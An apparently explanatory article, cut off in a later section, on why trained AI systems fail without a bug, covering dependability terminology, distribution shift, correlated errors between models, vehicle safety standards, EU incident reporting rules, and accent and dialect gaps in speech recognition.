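# How AI systems fail without a bug: brittleness, narrow competence and errors on ordinary inputs

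## What do engineers mean by a fault, a bug and a failure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes give wrong results even though their hardware is sound and their code does what the programmers intended. A calculator with a worn-out 7 key gives wrong totals, and replacing the key fixes it. A payroll program gives wrong totals because somebody typed 1.05 into the overtime formula instead of 1.5, and correcting the number fixes it. But when a speech recogniser writes "sheep" after a speaker with a healthy voice says "ship", an engineer who inspects it finds nothing wrong with the chips or the code. It is much harder to say how to fix the recogniser, and it is not obvious what to call its mistake.

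Engineers in dependable computing study when people can justifiably trust the service a computer delivers, and they have defined terms such as "fault" and "failure". A committee of specialists began work on the definitions in 1980, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) presents the result.

### From fault to failure

In their scheme, a *failure* is an event in which the service that a system delivers stops being correct. An *error* is a wrong state inside the system, which may later cause a failure if it spreads far enough. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

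The mistyped 1.05 in the payroll program may do nothing for weeks because nobody works overtime. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault in this condition dormant. When an employee stays late and the program runs the overtime formula, the fault becomes active. The computer's memory now holds a figure that is too low, and that figure is the error. A later routine may overwrite it, or a second, independent calculation may give a different result and stop the run. But if the figure passes through the remaining steps and reaches the payslip, the service has failed. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls the step from fault to error activation, the step from error to failure propagation, and the step from failure to a fault in another system causation. In this example, the wrong figure goes on to the bank, where it is an external fault in the bank's own system, and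 the chain starts again.

The definition includes the words "adjudged or hypothesized" because anyone who finds a cause can ask what caused it. The formula was wrong because a programmer slipped, and she slipped because she was tired. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell treat the fault as the cause where the investigator stops looking, so it depends on who is investigating. A repair shop may stop at the chip, while a semiconductor physicist would ask why the chip failed.

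In this sense, the recogniser has a fault too, because its mistake has some cause, perhaps the recordings it learned from or the decision to sell it to people who talk differently from those recordings. Engineers who say a system failed without a fault are using the word more narrowly, to mean that no part has broken and no line of code is wrong. This narrower sense separates the recogniser from the calculator. A *bug* is a fault in code that people wrote, which makes the program depart from what they meant it to do. "Malfunction" is looser, and in general use it covers any failure to work as intended.

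Other engineers put the same words in a different order, with the error first. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), a vocabulary published by three standards bodies as number 24765, first defines "error" as a human action that produces an incorrect result. A fault, or "bug", is the manifestation of that error in software, and a failure may follow when the program encounters the fault. The same entry for "error" also gives the 2004 sense, a wrong state of the system. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards. From here on, they have their 2004 meanings.

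Khlaaf also distinguishes between hardware, which fails at random, and software, which fails systematically. One calculator breaks this week while another lasts ten years, and engineers can measure the average time between failures. Every copy of the payroll program, however, underpays the same overtime until someone changes the design. The recogniser also fails systematically. If one copy mishears a certain recording, other copies generally will too, even on a new machine. Khlaaf argues that methods designed for random breakdowns are therefore unsuited to AI systems, because they do not uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures.

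### What a specification does

People can call a figure on a payslip wrong only if they have some idea of the right figure, which a specification supplies. Under one of the ISO/IEC/IEEE definitions, a specification identifies the requirements, design or expected behaviour of a system completely, precisely and verifiably. Verifiability is what matters to a tester, because she takes an input, works out from the document what the system should return, and compares that with what it does return.

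This is why a bug exists only relative to a specification, whether written or just understood. Suppose a program rounds 2.5 to 3. The line of code that does this is correct if the specification says to round halves up, but the same line is a bug if the specification says to round halves to the nearest even number, which would give 2.

Avižienis and colleagues define a failure against the system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do, rather than its specification, because the specification may describe that function badly. If a payroll specification leaves out public holidays and the programmers follow it exactly, everybody's pay will be wrong in December. The program complies with its specification but has still failed, and the fault is in the specification. People may notice such a failure only through its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it was one, so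 failures by this definition can be "subjective and disputable".

The recogniser's function is to write down what the speaker said, so "sheep" is a failure. In the 2004 terminology, it is a content failure, because the information is wrong rather than late, and an unsignalled one, because no warning came with it. Although the function is easy to state, nobody has a specification from which a tester could work out the correct words for any sound wave. If somebody could write one, a programmer could turn it into code, and the recogniser would not need training. Road-vehicle engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" for a specification or a performance that is inadequate although no part has malfunctioned.

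### A rule that nobody writes

Because the specification is missing, engineers train the system on examples, in this case recordings with correct transcripts. They write a program, called the model, whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which start at more or less arbitrary values. They also choose a score, called the loss, that measures how far an output is from the correct answer. A second program then runs through the examples repeatedly, each time adjusting the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

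A toy case fits in a few lines. A shop wants to predict its courier's charges from past bills. The model is

charge = w × weight

with a single adjustable number w, and the loss is the square of the gap between the predicted charge and the true one. One bill shows £6 for a 2 kg parcel. With w at 1 the model predicts £2, which is a gap of 4 and a loss of 16. Raising w to 2 gives £4 and a loss of 4. Raising it to 3 gives £6 and a loss of 0. The other bills agree, and w stays at 3. People chose the form of the model, the loss and the bills. Nobody typed the 3.

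A modern speech or language model has millions or billions of such numbers, and nobody can read its rule from them as one can read off the 3. The code around the numbers can contain bugs, such as a script that pairs recordings with the wrong transcripts, and a programmer can fix these in the usual way. But the rule that turns a sound into a word lies in the parameters, and no programmer wrote it down or checked it. Training can produce any rule that lowers the loss, including one that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training examples but not in the world at large.

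A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that the model has learned a good rule, because a model with enough parameters can store the answers. So engineers set some of the examples aside before training and measure the model's error on them at the end. This held-out test catches memorising, but the held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so the test can miss errors on other kinds of input.

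Suppose the courier caps its charges at £30. All the past bills were for parcels under 10 kg, so none of them reached the cap. With w at 3, the model fits both the training bills and the held-out bills perfectly. When the shop sends its first 20 kg parcel, the courier charges £30, but the model predicts £60. If a programmer had written the code from the courier's price list and left out the cap, that would be a bug, and anyone with the list could find where the code was wrong. The trained model contains no such mistake, because its arithmetic is right, its training went as planned, and 3 is the best possible fit to the bills.

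### What an average error leaves out

The parcel is an instance of something general, and stating it takes only a little notation. Let P be the training distribution, that is, the range of inputs x with their right answers y, together with how often each pair occurs. Let f be the trained model and L(f(x), y) its loss on one example. The average error of f on P is

R(f, P) = Σ P(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

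where the sum runs over all possible pairs. A held-out test estimates this quantity by taking the plain average of the loss over the test examples. (For a speech recogniser the usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.)

The sum weights each mistake by P(x, y), so a mistake on a rare input adds little to it. Suppose that 1% of the inputs in P are of some rare kind, and that the model gets 90% of these wrong but only 2% of the common ones. Its average error is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.90, or about 2.9%, which looks respectable. If the company then launches the product in a town where the rare kind makes up 60% of the inputs, the average error there is 0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.90, or about 55%. The model is the same in both places, but the weights P(x, y) have changed, and engineers call such a change distribution shift.

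If the rare kind never occurs in P, it has zero weight, and the model's error on it could be anything from 0 to 100% without changing R(f, P). A low average error on one distribution therefore doesn't by itself guarantee a low one on another. A guarantee requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related. For instance, if no pair (x, y) is more than c times as frequent in the new distribution as in the old, the new average error is at most c times the old one. In the town just described, c is at least 60, so this limit is at least 60 times 2.9%, or 174%, which is no help because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

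Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test set) measures what a system is capable of. They say that calling the system reliable also requires a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence, which is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same.

### Unfamiliar inputs and stated limits

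An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those the model learned from, such as the 20 kg parcel. It may still look ordinary to a person, as that parcel would to anyone at the courier's counter.

*Brittleness* is a large loss of performance after a small or ordinary change in the input or the setting. A speech recogniser is brittle if it transcribes a sentence correctly in a quiet kitchen but garbles the same sentence when the kettle is on. *Narrow competence* is good performance on one task or in one setting that does not carry over to nearby ones. A program that beats grandmasters at chess but cannot play draughts is narrowly competent. It need not be brittle, since it may play chess well from any position.

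An *operating domain* is the set of conditions that a system's makers designed it for, such as dry motorways in daylight for a lane-keeping system. The idea comes from automated driving, and Khlaaf proposes extending it to AI systems generally. She argues that developers of general-purpose models state no such limits, and that without them the number of possible uses makes the risks impossible to assess. Pan and colleagues ask for much the same thing, an operational envelope that specifies the intended users and the kinds of input to expect.

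A system may not work throughout its stated operating domain. People define the domain in words, but the training distribution depends on the examples they collect, and the two may not match. A company may declare that its speech recogniser is for adult speakers of English after gathering nearly all its recordings in two cities. A speaker from a third city is within the operating domain and using the product as the company intended, but her voice may be an out-of-distribution input. The held-out test used recordings from the same two cities, so it did not measure how well the recogniser would work for her.

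## How can an AI system fail when nothing in it is broken?

Suppose the speaker from the third city complains, and an engineer plays her recording on a second phone. The same wrong words appear, even though both phones' microphones work and the model does every multiplication correctly. The rule that training produced doesn't work for her voice.

### Five points of comparison

Such a failure differs from a hardware fault and from a bug in ways that matter to the people who deal with it. This table shows what is typically true of the worn-out calculator key, the mistyped overtime formula and the misheard word.

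| | Hardware fault | Software bug | Failure of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it violate a specification? | Yes, the part no longer meets its data sheet | Yes, the code departs from what its authors meant | Often no specification exists for single outputs |
| Can an engineer locate the cause? | Usually, in one part | Usually, in a few lines | Rarely, because the rule lies in millions of parameters |
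| Does the failure repeat? | Sometimes | Usually, in every copy | Usually, in every copy |
| Does it announce itself? | Often | Sometimes, by a crash | Seldom |
| Do spare copies help? | Yes, if they fail independently | No | No |

The recogniser may have a specification of a sort, such as a hospital's requirement that its word error rate stay below 5%. A recogniser that makes 40 errors in every 1,000 words meets that requirement, so the hospital can't call any one of those errors a breach of contract. With the payroll program, a single wrong payslip is enough to show that something is wrong.

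The engineer can record every step of the arithmetic that turned the sound of "ship" into the word "sheep", but she won't find a number that is wrong in the way that 1.05 was wrong. Each parameter also helps transcribe thousands of other words, most of them correctly, which is one reason such failures are harder to repair.

Programmers tend to regard a failure they can reproduce as half solved, because they can rerun the program and watch for the step that goes wrong. A trained model with fixed settings repeats its mistake every time, but this brings the engineer hardly any closer to a cause. Hardware failures are less regular. A worn key may fail on one press in five, and a stray particle that flips a bit in memory may never hit the same place again. Language models usually behave irregularly too, because their operators let them choose each piece of text by weighted random selection, so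 the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

Hardware often gives some sign of trouble. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on training a large language model, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Six of the interruptions came from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error.

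Chips rarely produce a wrong result without signalling an error, but this is normal for trained models. A payroll program that receives the word "banana" instead of a number of hours will probably stop with an error message. An image classifier with 1,000 categories will assign one of them to a photograph of television static, and its answer will have the same form as a correct one. Many classifiers also give a confidence score, but the score comes from the same parameters as the answer and can be wrong too.

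### Why a second copy gives the same wrong answer

Engineers protect critical equipment against hardware faults by running three units side by side and taking the majority answer. Let each unit fail on a given calculation with probability p = 0.001, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if at least two units fail, and the probability of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000002998

or about 3 in a million. (The formula assumes that the voting device never fails, and it counts every double failure as a wrong vote, even if the two broken units disagree.) Two extra units have made the arrangement more than 300 times as reliable as a single one.

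If three copies of one speech model replace the three units, and the model gets 1 recording in 1,000 wrong, all three copies get the same recordings wrong and the error rate stays at 1 in 1,000. The vote is also unanimous, which may make the wrong answer look more trustworthy. The same goes for three copies of the payroll program.

Many real arrangements lie somewhere between these two. Suppose that a fraction c of each unit's failures comes from a cause that strikes all three at once, such as a shared power supply. The chance of a wrong vote is then roughly

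cp + 3((1 − c)p)²

With c at 1%, this comes to about 13 in a million, more than four times the figure for fully independent units. With c at 10%, it is about 102 in a million. A small overlap in causes can therefore cancel most of the benefit of the spare units.

Random sampling in language models complicates this a little. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability q. If an operator asks three times and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. Voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% when the error is accidental (q = 0.1), but raises it from 90% to 97.2% when the error is systematic (q = 0.9).

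A buyer might instead take models from three different companies, hoping that they have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree one time in three. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using a measure that discounts chance agreement, Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

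The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong on the same question, which also affects how well a voting scheme works. Still, it means that agreement between two models is weaker evidence of a right answer than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated. Much of their training text probably comes from the same public sources, which would explain at least some of the overlap.

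### Malfunction and insufficiency in road vehicles

Car makers needed a name for this kind of failure early on, because an emergency brake that works exactly as built can still fail to detect a pedestrian. Their older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers risks from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions include random hardware faults, which would cover the worn-out key, and systematic faults such as bugs, which would cover the mistyped formula.

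A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the remaining hazards, which are caused by functional insufficiencies. ISO distinguishes insufficiencies of specification from insufficiencies of performance. Suppose the requirements for an emergency brake list cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but not horses. A brake that doesn't stop for a horse meets its requirements, but the specification is insufficient. If the requirements do include pedestrians but the camera can't make one out against a low sun, the performance is insufficient.

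The standard applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to assess what is happening around the vehicle. It covers misuse that makers could reasonably foresee, but not cyberattacks, deliberate abuse or faults covered by ISO 26262. Which of the two standards applies to a hazard depends on its cause. A cracked lens and an intact lens facing the sun may produce equally useless pictures, but only the cracked lens is a malfunction.

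Trained models fit readily into this scheme. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, reviewed 51 papers on ISO 21448 and automated driving. They treat biased or incomplete training data as a source of performance insufficiencies, along with poor generalisation to new events and inconsistent responses to similar inputs. They also note that engineers have no standardised conditions for specifying what an automated vehicle should do, and so have to keep adjusting the specification as they learn how vehicles behave on real roads. (ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into known and unknown ones partly for this reason.)

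A company that looks only for malfunctions can miss hazards that arise when nothing is broken. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hands-off driving, in which the car steers while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. This mode should engage only within its operating domain, for instance on divided highways with clear lane markings, and the perception software checks those conditions. If the software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, hands-off driving engages and the driver lets go of the wheel when they still need to steer.

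Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone can control it. Together, these ratings give a safety level from A to D, or the label QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality control is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues gave the unintended activation of hands-off driving the label QM because the driver is still in charge. When they analysed the same function under ISO 21448, they found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and that a driver could normally, but not always, control. One possible cause was a latent problem in what the model had learned.

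Abbaspour and colleagues work for Qualcomm, a chip maker. Their hypothetical example shows that a component can pass an analysis of malfunctions and still endanger a driver when every part of it works. It can't show how common such hazards are, because the researchers assumed that the remaining risk was above the acceptable limit and report no accidents.

### What officials mean by a malfunction

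European officials use "malfunction" much more broadly than these vehicle standards. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, including death, serious harm to health and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

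The Act does not define "incident" by itself, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains what the Commission means by incidents and malfunctions. A system malfunctions if any of its functions does not perform as intended, or if the system falls short of the performance the provider stated in its technical documentation. The Commission's examples of either are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The Commission therefore puts a crashed server and a misread photograph in the same category, whereas vehicle engineers would put them under different standards.

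The two halves of the Commission's definition can conflict. Suppose a provider documents that its system detects 97% of leaks in a gas network, and over a year the system misses exactly 3%. The system has performed as documented, so by that test it has not malfunctioned. But each missed leak is a misclassification. If one led to a fatal explosion, the provider would presumably have to report it, because the Commission wants to catch patterns of harm early and lists misclassifications without any allowance for an expected error rate.

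A broad definition suits that purpose because a provider may have to report an incident before it knows whether the cause was a bug, a broken sensor or a weak model. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives a provider at most 15 days to report after it becomes aware of a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The cause matters afterwards, when the provider has to investigate and correct the problem. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates and overwritten training datasets as examples of such changes, so a provider that quickly retrained its model could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

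The European Commission was supposed to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. It released the draft on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. When it proposed amendments to the Act later that month, it still listed the guidance as under preparation. No final version seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

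It is also unclear when the duty to report serious incidents begins. Digital Policy Alert (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*, lists it as in force since 2 August 2026. But the amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk moved to the same dates. The reporting duty therefore seems to exist but to have no systems to apply to until December 2027.

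The broadest use of the word "malfunction" comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment for governments that more than 100 experts helped to guide. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and count both reliability challenges and loss of control as malfunctions. The reliability challenges include fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary. Loss of control concerns AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Every component of such a system might be working properly, so "malfunction" here seems to mean little more than harm that the system's own behaviour causes and no user intended.

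### A difference of kind or of degree?

With so many definitions in use, the difference between a bug and a failure of a trained model may be only a matter of labels. The dependability scheme of 2004 gives some support to this view because it defines "fault" broadly. Avižienis and colleagues group faults into development, physical and interaction faults, and a development fault is any fault that arises while people are building the system. By that definition, the recogniser's two-city collection of recordings can count as a development fault, as can the mistyped 1.05.

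Calling such a gap a fault is useful when the builders could reasonably have done something else, for example if the company already planned to sell in the third city. The word becomes less useful the more broadly it is applied. No collection of recordings includes every voice, so if every gap counted, every speech recogniser would have a fault from its first day, and the word would no longer distinguish the ones that somebody built badly.

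Ordinary software often has a vague specification too. For example, programmers who write a search engine's ranking rules by hand can read every rule, but they have no document that fixes the right order of results for each query. If a user complains that the best page came ninth, they can't prove whether this is a bug. By contrast, a model trained to add two whole numbers has an exact specification. A wrong sum plainly violates it, but an engineer still can't point to the parameter that caused it.

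Like trained models, programs that people write separately can fail on the same difficult cases. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, collected 27 versions of one program that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but cases on which more than one failed were substantially more common than if the failures had been independent.

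On all five points in the table, then, the difference is one of degree. The strongest candidate for a difference in kind is that a person wrote the bug. A programmer who finds 1.05 in the overtime formula can ask what its author meant and correct it to 1.5. Nobody chose the individual parameter values in the recogniser, so there is no intended value to restore.

Even this difference is smaller in small models. The courier model from earlier had a single parameter, 3, which stands for £3 per kilogram, so a shopkeeper who knows the price list could correct it by hand. Correcting ten parameters this way would be awkward, and correcting a billion would be hopeless. The two sorts of failure are therefore best seen as differing in degree, but in large models the difference is so great that engineers need other methods to find and reduce the failures.

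### Real bugs that look like a weak model

AI systems contain a good deal of ordinary code, and that code has ordinary bugs. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues catalogued them in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), when most such systems were specialised models. They examined 1,059 items from the code-sharing site GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Their categories include faults in the model's structure, the format of its inputs, the training process and the use of graphics chips. They also count poor training data as a fault, though engineers working with ISO 21448 would more likely call it a source of insufficiency.

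A bug in training code can be hard to recognise because it may do its damage without stopping the program. If a script shifts every transcript by one place, so that each recording gets the words of the next one, training still finishes but produces a very bad speech recogniser. If the script instead mixes up one transcript in fifty, the recogniser might be only slightly worse than it should be, and the team might blame the difficulty of the task. Correcting the script does not improve the recogniser, because the effect of the bug is already in its parameters, so the team has to train it again.

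More recent systems have more code around the model. An *agent* is a language model that a program runs repeatedly so that it can plan steps and use tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sorted 385 faults from 40 public agent projects into 34 types. The most common root cause was mismatched data formats (28.0%), followed by changes in other software that the agent depended on (21.9%). Others were mundane errors, such as mishandling an expired password token or converting a date wrongly.

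Format mismatches are a mixed case. A language model asked for a delivery date might return "next Tuesday" when the surrounding program accepts only a date in figures. The answer is sensible English, and the program rejects it as intended. One could blame the model for ignoring the required format, or the programmer for trusting it to comply. Shah and colleagues describe such cases as breaches of contract between the model's probabilistic output and the fixed rules of the software that receives it. They add that weak error handling and sparse logs often hide the cause, which makes a simple mistake hard to diagnose.

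Their figures don't measure what share of all agent failures are bugs. They drew their sample from closed problem reports and accepted code changes, and filtered out problems that nobody could reproduce. This favours faults that someone could find and fix, and probably removes many failures that originate in the model's parameters. Some of the 145 practitioners who reviewed the categories suggested adding semantic failures, in which an output has the right form but the wrong meaning.

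The opposite mistake is to blame the model for a bug in the software that runs it. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had become worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the trouble to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that ran the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Another occasionally gave a high probability to text that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in replies to English questions. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and it sometimes corrupted the step that selects the most likely next pieces of text.

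These bugs had several of the features that the table lists for trained models. Most of the bad answers were fluent and came with no warning. The compiler bug's effects changed with unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it, so the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Anthropic's own quality tests missed the decline that users were describing, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. This is the company's own account, which outsiders couldn't fully check, but the technical detail it gives about the causes makes it plausible.

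A user who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether it came from such a bug or from a weak model. An engineer with access to the system can run the same parameters on a different type of chip, with different supporting software, and compare the answers to many questions. If the answers improve, the fault is in the original chips or the code around them. If they are equally bad, the engineer has reason to suspect the parameters, although a bug in the training code may have caused the fault in them.

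## Why does speech recognition fail on some accents and dialects?

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. The recogniser's training recordings didn't include the accent of the speaker from the third city. A recogniser may also make errors on someone whose dialect was missing from the recordings, even if they included her pronunciation. Missing accents and missing dialects cause errors at different steps in converting sound to words.

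### From sound to words

A microphone records changes in air pressure as a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second. Software cuts the list into overlapping slices, each about a fortieth of a second long, and measures the energy in each slice at low, middle and high frequencies. Most native English speakers pronounce the vowels in "ship" and "sheep" with clearly different energy patterns. Spanish has only one similar vowel, so a native Spanish speaker may pronounce the two words almost alike.

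In the traditional design, an acoustic model, trained on recordings, estimates how well the sound fits each possible word. A language model, trained on text, estimates how likely each word is in its context, whatever the sound. The recogniser then searches for the sequence of words W that gives the highest value of

P(X | W) × P(W)

where X is the sound, the first factor comes from the acoustic model and the second from the language model.

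Suppose a speaker's "ship" fits the acoustic model's pattern for "sheep" 20 times better than its pattern for "ship". If she says "we boarded the ship", the language model may give "ship" 100 times the probability of "sheep" after "we boarded the", so "ship" wins by 5 to 1. If she says "look at the ship", the language model may give both words about the same probability, so "sheep" wins by 20 to 1. She pronounces the word the same way both times, but only the first sentence has enough context to correct the error. Short sentences usually offer less context. *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* (Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, 2026) found that all 12 recognisers tested had higher error rates on sentences of fewer than five words.

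A dialect can cause errors in the second factor even when every sound is clear. Some speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) leave out forms of "be", as in "he a pastor". In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) measured how well language models predicted such phrases. Their measure was perplexity, roughly the number of reasonable ways to continue a phrase, so a lower figure means the phrase is easier to predict. For GPT-2, an early language model, the perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". A recogniser with a similar language model is liable to add the "'s" that the speaker left out.

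AAVE also has a habitual "be". "She be working" means that she usually works, not that she is working now. The 2022 review *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* describes a study in which Martin and Tang found that two recognisers, one of them Google's, did worse on the habitual "be" than on other uses of the word.

Many newer recognisers combine both models in one network. An encoder converts the sound into a more useful set of numbers, and a decoder then writes the text piece by piece, based partly on what it has already written. The decoder still learns which sequences of words are common, so both kinds of error remain possible.

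### Counting the errors

To calculate the word error rate, researchers compare the recogniser's transcript with one made by a person:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the human transcript. If someone says "my brother caught the last ship to Dover" and the recogniser writes "my brother cot the ship to do over", then "cot" for "caught" is a substitution, the missing "last" is a deletion, and "do over" for "Dover" is a substitution and an insertion. That makes four errors in eight words, or 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

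The formula gives every error the same weight. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, point out that "metrics" and "the mets" both have a 50% error rate as transcripts of "the metrics", though only the first keeps the meaning.

An average rate can also hide a group of speakers. If 90% of the speech in a test has an error rate of 5% and the other 10% has a rate of 35%, the average is

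0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 35% = 8%

A company could truthfully advertise an average error rate of 8%, although the smaller group has to correct about one word in three. If the next version lowers the larger group's error rate to 3% and raises the smaller group's to 45%, the average falls to 7.2% and the new version looks better.

A test's average error rate can hide failures on accented speech if little of the test speech is accented. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that only 12 of 61 developer evaluations of recent recognisers used test recordings chosen with some regard for different accents. In VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, accented English makes up 29 of 1,800 transcribed hours. If the error rate on those 29 hours rose by 50 percentage points, the average over the whole collection would rise by only about 0.8 points.

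### Black and white speakers in the United States

The best-known comparison of error rates for Black and white speakers is by Koenecke and colleagues, and it is now mainly a historical baseline. They tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. From each group they took 2,141 snippets of 5 to 50 seconds, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates (27% and 15%) and Apple's had the highest (45% and 23%).

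The gap was even wider among the worst transcripts. Error rates exceeded 50%, which could make a transcript useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the part of the recognisers that caused the errors. Vocabulary was not the problem, because 98 to 99% of the words that each group spoke appeared somewhere in each system's transcripts. They couldn't inspect the companies' language models, so they tested GPT-2 and two other public models instead. Phrases such as "he a pastor" had a high perplexity, but average perplexity was lower for the Black speakers than for the white speakers (45 against 55 with GPT-2), perhaps partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. If the companies' language models were similar, they should have made the Black speakers' interviews slightly easier to transcribe.

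That left the acoustic models as the possible source of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and about the same age had both said word for word. Error rates on these phrases were still about twice as high for the Black speakers (13% against 7% with Microsoft's system, for example). Since the words were the same, the difference had to come mainly from the sound. The researchers concluded that the likely cause was too little speech from Black people in the training data.

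But the sound of a recording also depends on the microphone and the room. Separate projects recorded the Black speakers in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) note that audio quality varies within the eastern collection. They also cite Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), who raised audio quality as a possible confounder, meaning a difference between the groups that could produce a gap by itself.

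Koenecke and colleagues found some evidence that dialect mattered. In a sample of 150 snippets from Black speakers, those with more features of AAVE tended to have more errors. Speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest such features, about 5 per 100 words, and the median error rate there was 20%, close to the rates in California. Speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, used about 19 per 100 words, and the median error rate there was 38%. This is what one would expect if dialect caused the errors, but recording quality may also have differed between the towns.

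Scott and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by taking all their recordings from one collection, made in Washington State under consistent conditions. They tested the 2022 versions of Amazon's, Apple's, Google's and IBM's systems on 16 people, who read single words inside the sentence "write ___ today". The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. IBM's system had the same error rate, 21%, for African American and white speakers.

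A gap can remain when region and recording conditions are the same, though here it was 5 points between Black and white speakers rather than 16. The smaller gap doesn't show that audio quality caused the other 11 points, because carefully read words are easier to transcribe than conversation, and each group had only four speakers.

Scott and colleagues also tried to trace errors to particular sounds. Many Americans in the West pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, but some speakers in the study pronounced them differently, and the recognisers sometimes wrote "cot" when those speakers said "caught". The recognisers also sometimes wrote "pen" for "pin" and "tess" for "test". Scott and colleagues conclude that differences in vowels are a main cause of the gap. Each example is convincing, but there are few of them. Of the 1,854 errors that Apple's system made on African American speakers, only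 13 coincided with one of the three tabulated sound features.

### Regional and foreign accents

Other accents can cause larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues tested nine systems from Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and three they had trained themselves, on speech from the Netherlands and Flanders. The speakers included native children, teenagers and older adults, and non-native children and adults. Most both read aloud and talked to a machine.

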